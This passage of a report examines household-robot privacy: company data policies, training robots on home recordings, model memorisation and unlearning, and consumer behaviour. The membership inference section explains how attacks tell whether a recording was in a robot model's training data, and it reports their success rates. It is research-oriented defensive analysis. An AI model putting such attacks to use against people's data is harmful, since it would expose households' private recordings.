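| Annotation | Staff of affiliates in China view objects that the AI can't identify | — | A contractor with view-only access | — |
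| What deletion covers | Not necessarily what Ecovacs already holds | No rule for robot recordings in the 2025 policy | The video, but not models already trained on it | — |

Ecovacs and 1X describe different protections when they talk about blurring people. Ecovacs says the vacuum itself does the blurring, which would protect people from everyone who later sees the picture, provided the vacuum detects them. 1X has described blurring people so that the operator can't see them. If 1X saves the unblurred video for training, its engineers or annotators could still see people's faces. A buyer would need to ask 1X whether it also blurs the saved video.

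Opting out also has different consequences. An Ecovacs owner who stays out of the programme loses nothing obvious. A NEO owner who declines operators may have to do some of the chores, and a Tau customer who declines recording has to find another cleaner. The same is presumably true of Shift's customers, since recording is the purpose of its offer. When people can avoid recording only by giving up the service, their agreement shows that they wanted a cheap cleaning, but not that they wanted to help train a robot or would have agreed to recording if Tau had offered an unrecorded visit for $60.

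### What a privacy notice can prove

Most of the answers in the table come from the companies themselves. A privacy notice sets out what a company permits itself to do, which can be more than it actually does. Lawyers often reserve broad rights in case the company needs them later. Tau's perpetual licence, for example, allows a video from 2026 to be watched in 2040 unless it has been deleted by then, though it may never be watched.

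Companies can also do more with data than their privacy notices say, as Amazon did with Alexa transcripts and Ring did with staff access to videos. They can change the notices as well. 1X reserves the right to modify its policy at any time and, unless the law requires more, will announce material changes by posting the new version with a new date.

Customers can check a few of these promises themselves. The adult at home during a Tau visit can see whether a robot goes into the bedroom, and a NEO owner will be able to see whether the ear rings change colour when an operator takes over. Researchers could record an Ecovacs vacuum's network traffic with the improvement programme on and then off, to see whether it uploads less. But none of these checks can show who opened a saved video on a company's servers, whether engineers built face templates from it, or whether the company left a deleted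 visit out of the next training run. An auditor would need access to the company's logs and training records to check those.

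## Experiments on training robots with household data

Experiments can partly test Tau's claim that it has to learn from real homes. Robotics researchers have trained control models on different amounts and kinds of recordings, then run them in places that were not in the recordings. A few experiments also measure what someone could learn about the training recordings from a finished model.

### How a robot learns from recordings

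Models that control robots doing housework mostly learn by imitating an operator's recorded demonstrations of a task, such as putting dishes in a sink. *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes one such model from the US company Physical Intelligence. The robots in the study have two arms, a wheeled base and four cameras, two of them on the wrists. Each training example contains camera images, the positions of the joints, a written instruction and the short sequence of movements that followed. Researchers call this kind of model, which turns images and an instruction into movements, a vision-language-action model.

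During training, the model receives the images and the instruction and predicts the movements. Software then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the movement the operator actually made becomes slightly more probable. It repeats this for batch after batch of examples to reduce the prediction error, or loss:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid o_i, \ell_i)$$

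Here $N$ is the number of examples, $o_i$ is what the robot sensed in example $i$, $\ell_i$ is the instruction, $a_i$ is the operator's movement and $\theta$ is the model's parameters. The loss is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the operator's real movement, averaged over all the examples, with the sign reversed. If that probability is 0.5 for one example, the loss on it is about 0.69, and at 0.9 the loss is about 0.11. In a second stage, π0.5 also learns to turn random noise into a smooth movement, and there the error is a squared difference instead of a logarithm.

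The training images contain faces and letters, and a model can learn any detail in them that helps it predict a movement, even though the loss does not reward it for learning who lives in the home.

A well-known weakness of imitation is that the operators are competent, so the recordings contain few mistakes, such as a plate slipping out of the gripper. When the robot makes a small mistake on its own, it ends up in a situation the recordings barely cover, where it is likely to make a bigger one. One remedy is for an operator to watch the robot work, take over when it goes wrong and save the recovery as new training examples. Black and colleagues used a related method in which people told the robot in words what to do next, such as "pick up the cup", while the trained model made the movements. Many of a robot's failures will happen in customers' homes, and *MolmoB0T* (2026), a paper on robots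 trained entirely in simulation, acknowledges that reliable use in the real world may still require recordings of such failures and of people stepping in.

### More homes or more hours

Black and colleagues recorded about 400 hours of household tasks with wheeled robots in about 100 homes, or roughly four hours per home. To isolate the effect of the number of homes, they trained versions of the model on recordings from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations. Every version received the same number of distinct examples, so versions trained on fewer homes had more examples from each home.

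They then tested all the versions in mock kitchens and bedrooms that were not in the training set. The tasks were putting dishes in a sink, putting items in a drawer, putting away laundry and making a bed. Performance generally improved with more locations, and the version trained on 104 locations did about as well as a comparison model trained on recordings from the test rooms. In a separate test, the robot had to pick out whichever object the instruction named. Its success rate also rose steadily with the number of locations, but more slowly for unfamiliar types of object.

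The figure of 104 understates how many homes contributed. In the first training stage of the full model, 97.6% of the examples came from other sources, including the web, laboratories and stationary robot arms the company had set up in a wider range of homes. The location experiment seems to have kept the recordings from those arms in its training data. Versions trained without the other sources did much worse, even when they were trained on recordings from the test rooms.

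*Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) had earlier found a similar pattern for simpler tasks. Performance in new places followed roughly a power law in the number of training environments. Recordings from 32 environments, with one object and 50 demonstrations in each, were enough for about 90% success with new objects in new places. *HubEgo-100K* (2026), a later paper on first-person video, reviews these results and reports that the score on a water-pouring task rose from 0.14 with one training environment to 0.74 with sixteen. Extra demonstrations stopped helping at about 50 per combination of environment and object. *EgoVerse* (2026) also found that new scenes eventually mattered more than extra recordings of the same scenes, although it mainly measured prediction error rather than a robot's performance.

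These results weaken the case for filming the same household for years. If Tau cleans a home every week, the first few recordings probably contain most of what a model can learn there about unfamiliar homes. Later recordings could still capture rare mistakes or help the robot work in that particular home.

Newer studies use far more data, but they usually vary the hours of data rather than the number of homes. Xiaomi's robotics team used hand-held grippers to record over 100,000 hours of data in homes, offices, industrial sites and other places. The experiment in *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) trained models on up to about 20,000 of those hours and tested them on four tasks, such as tidying shoes, in rooms that were not in their training data.

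| Hours of gripper recordings | Success in new rooms |
|---|---|
| None | 26% |
| About 2,500 | 53% |
| About 10,000 | 69% |
| About 20,000 | 75% |

The first 2,500 hours of recordings raised performance by about 11 percentage points per thousand hours, and the last 10,000 by 0.6. The paper reports no sign of saturation, which is fair because performance was still rising, but each additional hour improved it far less by the end.

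In *UniWAM* (2026), each doubling of the data lowers the prediction error by about 0.002. The fitted formula is $L(D) \approx 0.03205 - 0.00302 \ln D$, where $D$ is the number of hours. The formula can't hold forever, because it predicts an error of zero at roughly 41,000 hours. *EgoScale* (2026), which trained on first-person video of people, reports "no evidence of diminishing returns" in the range it tested. The disagreement may be partly about how to draw the chart, since a fixed gain per doubling looks like a straight line on a logarithmic axis even though each extra hour adds less.

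The number of tasks a robot can do at all also grows with more training data. In *GE-Act 2.0* (2026), the number of simple tasks at which one robot succeeded at least once nearly doubled, from 39 to 76, as training data increased a hundredfold, from 300 to 30,000 hours. The larger runs did not use matched amounts of computing power.

The gains from adding robot recordings clearly levelled off in one study, *Open-HumanWAM* (2026). Success in varied simulated scenes rose to 70.96% with 8,475 hours of recordings but was 70.80% with 14,618 hours. The paper attributes this to the limited variety of scenes in teleoperated recordings. Adding almost 46,000 hours of first-person video of people raised success to 74.36%. In *UniWAM*, however, such video made performance worse when the total amount of data was small.

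So companies have reason to keep looking for new homes, though each one adds less than the last. They have a weaker case for keeping every hour of footage from homes they have already filmed.

### Rented, staged and simulated homes

In September 2026, Figure, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, tested its Helix 2.5 model in 30 Bay Area homes. Its chief executive, Adcock (2026), wrote on X that the company had rented the homes. The robots tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds. They completed 237 of 420 trials, or 56%, according to *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (爱范儿, 2026). *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that a model without Index, Figure's large collection of recordings of human behaviour, completed 9%.

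腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* explains that the robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys to pass the tidying test, and that a single safety intervention counted as a failure. However, the robots had already learned the three chores from recordings made elsewhere. Some of Figure's peers deny that the model generalises at all, according to the headline of 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026). The test does show that the robots could do the same chores in new rooms with new objects, but not that they could do any chore in any home.

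Rented homes therefore work for testing, and companies can test there without filming a customer's family. Staged rooms can work too, since Black and colleagues found that results in their mock rooms were representative of those in three real homes. It is harder to judge whether rented or staged homes work for training, because none of these experiments compares a model trained in them with one trained in the same number of occupied homes. Rented homes can provide different layouts, furniture and lighting, but they are less likely to include a toddler who takes away an object during a task.

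Figure's approach also shifts some of the recording of daily life from its own customers to other people. 腾讯科技 reports that Index grows by about 35 minutes of human experience every second, as much as 2,100 people would produce by recording around the clock. In *Project Go-Big*, Figure announced a data partnership with Brookfield, which owns more than 100,000 residential units. That is the number of units Brookfield owns, not the number Figure has filmed.

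Training in simulation avoids this. *MolmoB0T* describes a model trained only on simulated demonstrations, drawn from a dataset of 1.7 million. In 120 real-world trials of picking up and placing objects, it succeeded 79.2% of the time, compared with 39.2% for a version of π0.5 trained on more than 10,000 hours of real robot recordings. To check whether the data explained the difference, the researchers also trained a model with the same design as π0, the predecessor of π0.5, on simulated data. It did much better than the original π0.

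The simulator handles rigid objects and hinged ones such as doors, but not cloth, so it can't yet produce training data for towels or beds. In the real door-opening test, the robot failed to open the door in seven of nine trials, partly because of hardware faults. The researchers expect simulation to greatly reduce the need for real recordings but not eliminate it.

In their experiment, training in more simulated houses had little effect on how well the robot picked up objects when the number of demonstrations was fixed. By contrast, *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, reports gains from increasing the number of simulated houses from 10 to 10,000. Picking up an object may depend less on the room than tidying a kitchen does. Each simulated house also had several rooms, so even the smaller sets were quite varied.

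Simulated homes don't have to be exact copies of real ones. The survey describes a test on cabinets in which a model trained in an exact digital copy of the real scene succeeded 100% of the time in simulation but 25% in reality. Training on varied near-copies raised the real success rate to 90%. *RoboCasa365* (2026) built its simulated kitchens as near-copies of those in 50 American homes listed on the property site Zillow. The designers got realistic floor plans without recording in anyone's kitchen, although the sellers presumably didn't publish their listings to train robots.

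### What a trained model keeps

Membership inference tests whether a particular recording was in a model's training set. It offers a partial check on a company's promise to leave a household's recordings out of training, but outsiders can also use it to violate the household's privacy.

In *Membership Inference Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) report what they call the first systematic study of whether an attacker can tell if a recording was used to train a robot control model. They took models that already had general training, trained them further on half of the demonstrations in LIBERO, a set of simulated robot tasks, and held back the other half for comparison. The simplest attack gives the model a picture and an instruction from a recording and compares its predicted movement with the recorded one. A close match suggests that the recording was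 in the training set.

The usual score for such attacks, the AUC, is the chance that the attack rates a random recording from the training set as more likely to be training data than a random one from outside it. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Using a single moment of a recording, this attack scored about 0.92 on one model, OpenVLA, and 0.97 on another, π0-fast. Using whole recordings, it scored 1.00 and 0.97 respectively. The attack needs only the movements the model produces, not access to its internals. When the researchers set the single-moment attack on OpenVLA to wrongly flag 1% of outside examples, it correctly identified about 70% of the training examples.

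Another attack doesn't need the recorded movements and relies only on how smooth the predicted movements are. The paper's summary highlights the attack's near-perfect result on OpenVLA, but it averaged only about 0.61 on π0-fast and ranged from 0.53 to 0.62 on π0.5, so it doesn't seem to be a general threat.

The tests favoured the attacker because each version was trained on only about 200 demonstrations, and by a rough count the OpenVLA versions went through each one about a hundred times. A model trained on 100,000 hours of recordings would have far fewer chances to retain any one example. Peng and colleagues point out that membership inference is harder on large language models for much the same reason. They did not test a robot model's original large-scale training. The recordings were also simulated, so nobody has shown that the attack works on footage from a family's kitchen.

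Control models can memorise layouts. In *An Empirical Study and Open Testbed for Federated Fine-Tuning*, Duan, Xie and colleagues (2026) moved the objects in simulated scenes that the control model π0.5 had trained on, and its success rate fell from 97% to 22.5%. They cite earlier work that attributes such failures to models memorising where objects stood in the training scenes and continuing to reach for the same spots.

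Neither result means that someone can extract a picture of a bedroom from a robot. A membership test only confirms that a recording the attacker already has was used for training. Researchers have recovered recognisable training images from image generators and whole passages from language models, but the robot experiments described here recovered neither. Pictures would also be hard to recover from a model that outputs only movements. The risk may be greater with world-action models, a newer type that predicts future camera images as well as movements.

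A household would find it hard to use the method as an audit. The most reliable attack requires the video, the matching motor commands and a way to run the model, and the company usually holds all three.

### Deleting footage and unlearning

Training produces a file of parameters. The file does not list or link to the recordings used to train the model, and each recording may have changed billions of parameters by tiny amounts. Deleting the footage afterwards changes neither the file nor the copies in customers' robots, which is why Tau tells customers that it can't "un-train" a model. Physical Intelligence has released π0.5 openly, so it could not recall every copy.

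Retraining from the beginning without the footage removes its influence, provided that the company also replaces every model it built on the old one. But when Black and colleagues studied the effect of the number of homes, they did not repeat the full training for each of the six sets of locations because it would have taken a prohibitive amount of computing. A company is therefore very unlikely to retrain fully for each customer who leaves. It could instead collect deletion requests and leave those recordings out of the next full training run. It could also use home recordings only in the last stage of training and repeat just that stage.

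Machine unlearning tries to change a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never received certain data. Most of the work on robots has a different aim. *VLA-Forget* (2026) addresses requests to remove a concept or behaviour, such as recognising a sensitive object or making an unsafe movement. *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) removes recurring mistakes. Both methods could make robots safer, but removing everything that a model learned from one household's 50 visits is a different task.

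*VLA-Forget* explains why a partial edit can fail. The part of the model that processes images may hold a trace of the unwanted data, but so may the parts that link images to words and choose movements. If engineers edit only the image-processing part, the robot might no longer recognise an object but still reach for it in the same way.

A household would also want proof that its recordings no longer influence the model. The best test is to compare the edited model with one retrained without the recordings, but a company that could afford to retrain wouldn't need to edit. It is cheaper to run a membership test before and after the edit. If the score falls to 0.5, which is chance level, that test can no longer detect the recordings, though a better one might. Regulators that order a company to delete a model avoid this problem, because they don't have to establish what the model retains.

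### What it costs to collect less

**On-device processing.** The computing hardware a robot can carry limits the size of the control model it can run on board. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* compared three sizes of model trained on the same data. The smallest, with 2.6 billion parameters, succeeded in 61% of trials in new rooms, the middle one (5.1 billion) in 75% and the largest (10.5 billion) in 79%. *MolmoB0T* includes a much smaller model, meant to run on the robot. In simulation it did worse than the large model, by an amount that depended heavily on the chore. It opened doors 59% of the time, against 70%, but picked up objects only 10.5% of the time, against 45%.

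The industry is not clearly moving towards on-device processing. Physical Intelligence offers developers its latest models through servers it manages (*Frontier Models for Every Robot*, 2026), so a robot that uses the service has to send its observations there. Even a robot that processes everything on board can save video and upload it later, so households need a separate promise about the use of their video for training.

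In **federated learning**, recordings stay where they were made. A server sends the current model to every site, and each site trains it on its own recordings and returns only the changed parameters. The server then averages the parameters and repeats the process. Duan and colleagues compared this with ordinary training on pooled recordings.

| Test | Pooled recordings | Federated |
|---|---|---|
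| π0.5, 40 simulated tasks | 97.0% | 97.5% |
| GR00T N1.7, 40 simulated tasks | 96.8% | 91.0% |
| SmolVLA, 40 simulated tasks | 90.0% | 75.3% |
| π0.5, real arms at two sites | 70.8% | 55.0% |
| π0.5, real arms at three sites | 67.8% | 43.3% |

SmolVLA did badly because it had only about 100 hours of earlier training, so each site's version had to change a lot, and averaging very different versions gives a poor result. The losses on real arms are more worrying. The arms were all the same model, but their calibration differed so much that the typical wrist positions at two sites were about 100 degrees apart. The federated model usually reached the right cube but then failed to grip or stack it properly.

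The robots were low-cost arms stacking cubes, and a manufacturer could calibrate its robots more consistently, so the gap might be smaller for a commercial humanoid. An earlier paper, *FedVLA* (2025), reports that federated training performed comparably to pooled training in both simulated and real tests. When Duan and colleagues moved the objects in the simulated scenes, the federated π0.5 succeeded 43% of the time, about twice as often as the pooled version. They suggest that averaging cancels out some of the memorised layouts.

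The data transfer would be manageable. Sending all of π0.5 takes 7.2 gigabytes per round, but training a small add-on instead reduces this to 0.24 gigabytes. In simulation, the add-on gave the same success rate after 100 rounds, which would total about 24 gigabytes from each home. *RoboFL* (2026) warns that the parameters returned in federated learning may still leak information, and it offers no formal guarantee against this. The problem of deletion also remains, because the finished model has still learned from the household.

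**Adding randomness.** Peng and colleagues also tested ways to hide which recordings a model had trained on. Randomly switching off parts of OpenVLA while it ran cut the attack's score from about 0.92 to 0.72, and the robot completed 67% of its tasks, compared with a little over 70% normally. Adding noise to the movements also protected the recordings but made the robot much worse at its tasks, because the fine detail that reveals whether the model trained on a recording is also needed for a precise grip.

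**Blurred views.** In *The Privacy-Utility Tradeoff for Remotely Teleoperated Robots* (2015), Butler and colleagues had people control a robot through several visual filters. They found a filter that balanced privacy against the operator's ability to do the task they studied. The study doesn't show whether that filter would work for other tasks, such as washing glasses or sorting medicines, or how well a model learns from filtered video. Peng and colleagues found that strongly distorting the camera images could ruin a robot's performance, but their model had trained on much clearer images. Training on blurred images from the start might work better.

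**Sensors without cameras.** Many robot vacuums navigate without a camera, so the loss of performance in floor cleaning is known to be tolerable. All the control models in the experiments described here use camera images, so the experiments don't show how much performance a robot with arms would lose without them. A depth sensor could show a robot where a cup is but not whether it is dirty, and touch sensors work only once the hand reaches the object. A humanoid that does general housework will probably need cameras for some time, which makes the company's later use of the images more important.

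## How users judge the risk and what they buy

Households could push manufacturers to collect less data by buying from the companies with the best privacy terms. For that to work, people have to care about the data, be able to tell good terms from bad ones, and buy accordingly. Researchers know more about people's stated views than about their behavior.

### Interviews with 19 owners of smart devices

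For *Is it always watching?*, researchers interviewed 19 American adults in March and April 2024 about social robots, which talk and respond to people at home. All of them owned a smart home device and had used an AI chatbot. The recruitment notice did not mention privacy, and the interviewers raised it only in the last part of the interview. They also pretended to be helping a company with a real product so that people would take the robot seriously.

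Nearly all the participants brought up privacy before the interviewers did, but most had little or no concern when they imagined buying the robot for themselves. They worried more about a robot for a child. Most had at least one privacy or security concern, and one mother thought of the camera seeing her daughter get changed. When they imagined sharing the robot with other people in the home, about half worried that it would leak their information to the others. Only a few focused on whether the others would mind being recorded.

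Some participants were resigned. One called it "terrifying" to think how much Meta, Apple and Google know, but considered it part of the "social contract" with these companies. Others didn't know enough to judge the risk. One woman said the idea was so new that she "wouldn't even know where to begin". Another participant expected HIPAA, the US health privacy law, to cover a robot that helps with medical care. In fact, HIPAA applies only if an organisation such as a healthcare provider or insurer supplies the robot. No participant mentioned that a model might memorise recordings.

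Interviews like these can uncover worries that a questionnaire would miss, but they are a poor guide to how common those worries are. If 9 of 19 randomly chosen people share a worry, the true proportion could be from about 27% to 68%. These 19 were not a random sample, as most were well educated and between 35 and 54. The interviews also presented the scenarios in a fixed order, which may have affected the difference between responses to a robot for oneself and a robot for a child.

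### Asking permission raised trust more than explaining

Nilgar, Dietrich and Van Laerhoven (2025), in *Privacy Perceptions in Robot-Assisted Well-Being Coaching*, tested which features make people comfortable with a robot that knows a lot about them. They showed 200 people, about two thirds of them in the UK, four videos of roughly two minutes each. In each video, an animated robot on a screen helped a human coach by sharing data from a client's activity tracker, including exercise and a "date night" that might have involved "an intimate activity". Viewers imagined being the client and rated each robot from 1 to 7.

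| Explained fully what it had inferred | Asked permission first | Spoke up unprompted | Handled privacy appropriately | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Yes | 2.77 | 3.96 |
| Yes | No | No | 2.94 | 4.10 |
| No | Yes | No | 4.17 | 4.46 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 4.75 | 4.81 |

On average, the two robots that asked permission scored 1.6 points higher on privacy and 0.6 points higher on trust than the two that didn't. Robots that gave a fuller explanation scored about 0.4 points higher on privacy and 0.2 points higher on trust, but the researchers found no evidence that the fuller explanation improved the privacy rating.

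The experiment tested only four of the eight possible combinations of the three features, so it can't completely separate the effect of asking permission from a combined effect of the other two. A combined effect seems unlikely to explain the whole 1.6-point difference, but the smaller differences are much less certain.

In the videos where the robot asked permission, the client let it share everything, so viewers rated the robot that asked higher even though it revealed the same kind of information. This suggests that a manufacturer could earn more trust by adding a consent screen, even if almost everyone pressed "yes" and the robot collected just as much data.

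The results may not apply to robot vacuums. The robot in the videos passed information to a coach in the room, and 183 of the 200 viewers thought the robot belonged to the coach or a third party. A Honda research institute funded the study. Experiments with imagined situations are good for comparing designs, since everyone reacts to the same videos, but they can't show whether people would pay for the better design or still read its permission requests after a month.

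### A stranger at the controls

In *Preserving Sense of Agency*, Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025) surveyed 21 people about a household robot that a remote professional controls. The participants were aged 18 to 34 and at an American university, and 18 of them were women. They watched a video of Stretch, a wheeled robot with one arm, then considered four versions of it and rated on a five-point scale how much in control each would make them feel.

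The model predicts a sense-of-control score of 3.4 for a robot that the owner drives, 2.5 for one that the owner has taught, 1.5 for a fully autonomous one and 1.4 for one with a remote operator. Among people who said they trusted the remote operator, the score for that robot rises to 2.6. A manufacturer that earned its customers' trust might therefore recover more than half of the sense of control lost when a remote operator replaces the owner.

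Participants' preferences about who should control the robot depended on the chore. For watering plants or fetching the post, about a third objected to the operator on security or trust grounds, and one didn't want a stranger to see their packages and possibly their address. Some liked having a human operator feed the dog, which one compared to hiring a pet sitter. For fetching medicine or making a snack for a child with allergies, most wanted to control the robot themselves.

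A third of 21 people is only seven, and none of them had lived with the robot they were judging. The survey also described an operator who could log in whenever the robot was on. 1X says that NEO's owners must approve each session, so these answers may overstate how many people would object to NEO. But NEO also has a more human shape, and the survey can't show whether that would make people more or less comfortable.

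Participants in all three studies judged robots they didn't own, as did the 90 people whom Windl and colleagues asked about imaginary assistants. Someone who has had a vacuum for three years may have stopped noticing its camera, or may have learned from the app how much it photographs. *Is it always watching?* summarises an earlier study of YouTube and Bilibili reviews of social home robots, which comes a little closer to ordinary product use. Privacy accounted for only 7% of the comments, but people who had decided against a robot because of its camera may not have been watching reviews of it.

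### Settings that few people change

Smart cameras and speakers provide some evidence of how users behave. Hardly any Ring customers turned on two-factor authentication in 2019, and Amazon said very few Echo users chose the setting that kept voice recordings off its servers.

Customers may still have cared, since the Echo setting wasn't available to everyone and people rarely change default settings of any kind. Some people do use the controls. One of the 19 interviewees regularly deleted all the voice recordings from a smart speaker.

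Data on how many owners opt in to or out of training would be more informative than most surveys. Ecovacs can count the owners who have joined its improvement programme, and 1X will be able to count the NEO owners who opt out. The two rates wouldn't be directly comparable, because the same people can choose very differently depending on whether the default is "no" or "yes". According to Bizhankook's *Chinese firms dominate the robot vacuum market*, Xiaomi says its newest vacuums in South Korea come with AI recognition, video management and live viewing switched off. The share of owners who switch each feature on would show how many want it enough to use the camera.

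Evidence of boycotts is even weaker. 류 (2026) reports in *성장 격차 벌어지는 글로벌 '로청' 시장…3Q 로보락 홀로 매출·이익 30%↑* that Ecovacs's sales rose in the third quarter of 2026, two years after the hijackings, although its profit fell sharply. That rules out a collapse in sales, but they might have risen faster without the hijackings. Return rates in the weeks after a leak would be better evidence, but they would still exclude people who were not customers, such as the iRobot testers who felt misled.

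### Roborock's sales in South Korea

South Korea seems to offer a real test of whether privacy affects purchases. In February 2025, Roborock faced questions there about its privacy policy. The Asia Economy opinion column *Roborock Targeting Korea, Start by Managing Data Properly* objected that the policy let the company share customers' information with unnamed affiliates and service providers without their consent. Executives acknowledged that people could interpret the policy differently. They said vacuums released after 2020 sent personal information to Roborock's own servers in the United States, and that its Chinese headquarters didn't collect it. The controversy later led to a summons from a National Assembly committee.

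Roborock nevertheless said that its share of the Korean market passed 50% in 2025, up from the mid-40s, according to Asia Economy's *Roborock Surpasses Majority Market Share in Korea*. That growth doesn't establish whether Koreans care about privacy when they buy a vacuum.

Figures for Roborock's market share vary a lot by source. Roborock put its share at 46.5% for the first half of 2024, according to 황's *로봇청소기 넘어 냉장고·세탁기까지* (2026). Industry data cited by KED Global (2024) put it at nearly 40% that August, with Samsung in the mid-30s. Among vacuums that cost more than 1.3 million won (roughly $900), Roborock's share fell by nearly 10 percentage points, to the mid-50s, in the first half of 2025, when the dispute over its policy was recent, according to data obtained by Asia Economy for *Roborock's Throne Shaken* (2025).

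Privacy doesn't explain that fall well either. Dreame, another Chinese brand, gained the most, rising from 5% to 12%, while Samsung stayed in the high teens. Samsung did much better among mid-priced vacuums, where its share rose from the 10–19% range to the mid-30s. According to the article, Korean companies failed to benefit from the security problems, but its data end in June 2025. The official security test results came out in September, so the data don't cover buyers' response to them.

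The September results also gave buyers no obvious reason to avoid Roborock, because press reports described specific flaws in the other three Chinese brands' models but none in Roborock's. Someone who followed the news closely and wanted a Chinese vacuum could sensibly have switched to Roborock, so some of its growth in late 2025 might have come from buyers who did care about security.

By February 2026, shops had cut the price of the Ecovacs X8 Pro Omni, one of the models with reported flaws, by 44%. They had also cut the price of the V50 Ultra, a Chinese vacuum that was not in the test, by 39%, and the prices of older Samsung and LG models by 28–29%. Bad publicity may account for part of the difference, but retailers were clearing unsold stock of many brands.

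Samsung and LG had also postponed their new models, which were still unavailable in late 2025. Samsung released its new vacuum in early 2026 with a security chip and encrypted video. The company sold more than 20,000 vacuums in May, about 60% more than a year earlier, according to Asia Economy's *Samsung 'Bespoke AI Steam' Robot Vacuum Surpasses 20,000 Monthly Sales*. In June it sold about 50,000, according to an industry estimate in Bizhankook. 황 (2026), in *팝업 열고 '한국 안방' 파고드는 中 가전*, cites an estimate that Samsung averaged more than 50% of the market in June and July, while Roborock had between 30% and 40%.

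This looks like a delayed response to security concerns, but a promotion in June also gave buyers 20% of the price back in gift certificates. The new vacuums had other attractions too. *삼성·LG 로봇청소기 '권토중래'···美 규제가 기회로* (고, 2026) reports that LG's model, whose early sales were about three times those of its predecessor, cleans with steam at 100°C and recognises about 120 kinds of object. IDC still ranked Roborock first in Korea by shipments in 2026, according to 박. Both rankings could be right, because shipments count machines leaving the manufacturer and Samsung's estimated lead covers only two months.

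In a growing market, a company's sales can also rise while it loses customers. The research firm GfK expects Koreans to spend more than 1 trillion won on robot vacuums in 2026, up from about 430 billion in 2023. A company whose share fell from 45% to 30% in that time would still increase its sales from about 194 billion won to 300 billion.

Manufacturers have better sales data than the public does, and they act as though some buyers care how their data is handled. 황 reports that Dreame moved Korean users' data from Singapore to a server in Korea in late 2025. Roborock opened its Trust Center and updated its security policies. These measures cost money, though some may have been aimed at politicians as much as at customers.

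### Why people might worry and still buy

There are at least five explanations for the gap between stated concern and purchases. They can all be true of different buyers.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it | Data that would test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low concern | Most interviewees were relaxed about a robot for themselves | Nearly all of them raised privacy unprompted | How many buyers choose a more private version at the same price |
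| Lack of information | Nobody mentioned memorisation; one person misunderstood health privacy law | The Korean dispute was widely reported | Purchases by shoppers who do and don't see a short, clear privacy label |
| Resignation | Some interviewees saw data collection as inevitable | Some people delete recordings or ask for an off switch | Whether buyers believe a company's promise to keep images on the robot |
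| No comparable alternative | Samsung's sales rose after it launched new models | A large refund also boosted them | Sales of equally good vacuums with different privacy terms |
| Trust in regulators | An interviewee relied on medical privacy rules | Other interviewees wanted stronger rules | Purchases after shoppers learn which rules actually apply |

An online shop could test most of these explanations in one experiment by selling the same vacuum in two versions, one that sends pictures to the manufacturer and one that keeps them on the robot, and randomly varying the price difference. If most buyers chose the private version when it cost no more, but few would pay an extra 50,000 won for it, they would seem to care about privacy, but not very much. If many passed it up even at the same price, the shop could ask whether they believed the pictures would stay on the robot. Buyers who didn't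 care about privacy would have no particular reason to doubt it, while resigned buyers might assume the company would get the pictures anyway.

The shop could also pick half of its customers at random and tell them who can view the pictures. If they then chose very differently from the other half, that would suggest a lack of information. A similar test could tell some Korean shoppers that their country had no binding minimum security standard, as 류 reported in July 2026, to see whether the others had been relying on one.

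Weekly sales and prices for the six models in the Korean test would also help. If sales of the Dreame and Ecovacs models fell relative to the other four after 2 September 2025, that would suggest buyers had reacted to the findings. Annual market shares are too coarse because they combine the test's effect with the effects of launches, discounts and holidays.

On present evidence, Roborock probably succeeded in 2025 more because buyers had no comparable alternative than because they were indifferent to the risk. Korean companies had little new to offer that year, and Samsung recovered quickly once it did. But the refund makes it impossible to say how much of the recovery came from better security, better cleaning or a lower price.

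### Who the studies leave out

Sales figures reflect one decision per vacuum, usually by the person who pays, so they don't measure the views of a flatmate who argued against buying it or a cleaner who only discovered the camera at work. A nanny who dislikes the robot can't return it, and might risk the job by asking the family to turn it off.

The 19 interviews had a similar gap. The researchers recruited only people who owned a smart home device, which excluded those who only live or work around one. They asked adults to imagine how a robot would affect children and elderly relatives, and most participants were comfortable buying one for an elderly family member. The relative might disagree, especially if the robot's purpose is to report a fall to a son or daughter.

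*Is it always watching?* describes two earlier studies that paid more attention to other members of the household. In a survey of US adults, 80% of whom were parents, participants saw social robots as useful in shared spaces such as living rooms but were more concerned about guests and children, who may understand the risks less well. In a workshop with six families, parents and children discussed which privacy-sensitive tasks a robot should do. Their decisions depended on the task, so a researcher who asked only whether a child "accepts" the robot would miss these differences.

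Researchers have studied bystanders more in smart homes generally than around home robots, as the review by Saqib and colleagues shows. Similar studies of home robots could recruit workers through cleaning agencies and nanny networks instead of asking owners to speak for their employees. Researchers would need to interview the workers away from their employers, and preferably away from the robot.

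Yang and colleagues also call for studies with physically disabled people. Someone who can't fetch their own medicine might gain far more from a remotely operated robot than a healthy 25-year-old would, and might find it much harder to turn the operator away.

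## Whether manufacturers' incentives conflict with household interests

Few buyers seem to choose a robot mainly for its privacy terms, so households depend heavily on whether manufacturers have their own reasons to treat recordings as the household would want. Some people call the problem misalignment, the term AI researchers use when a trained system pursues aims its users don't share. People who use the word about home robots can confuse the claim that the company gains from data the household would rather keep with the claim that the trained robot itself pursues aims the household doesn't share. Either can be true without the other, since a company could exploit recordings from a perfectly obedient robot, and a robot could learn to do the wrong thing even if its manufacturer is scrupulous.

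### What would count as evidence

Customers may be happy for a company to earn money from recordings of their homes, so those earnings alone don't show a conflict of interest. To show one, someone would need evidence that the company collects or keeps more than the service requires, that it gains by doing so, and that the household would refuse if it understood the terms and could refuse without losing the service. Internal documents or a price experiment would help. If Tau offered the same cleaning without recording for $60, its bookings would show how many customers would pay the extra $30 to avoid being recorded.

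The FTC's complaint about Alexa comes fairly close to this standard, since the FTC alleged that Amazon kept children's recordings longer than the service required and gained training data by doing so. But no court tested the allegations.

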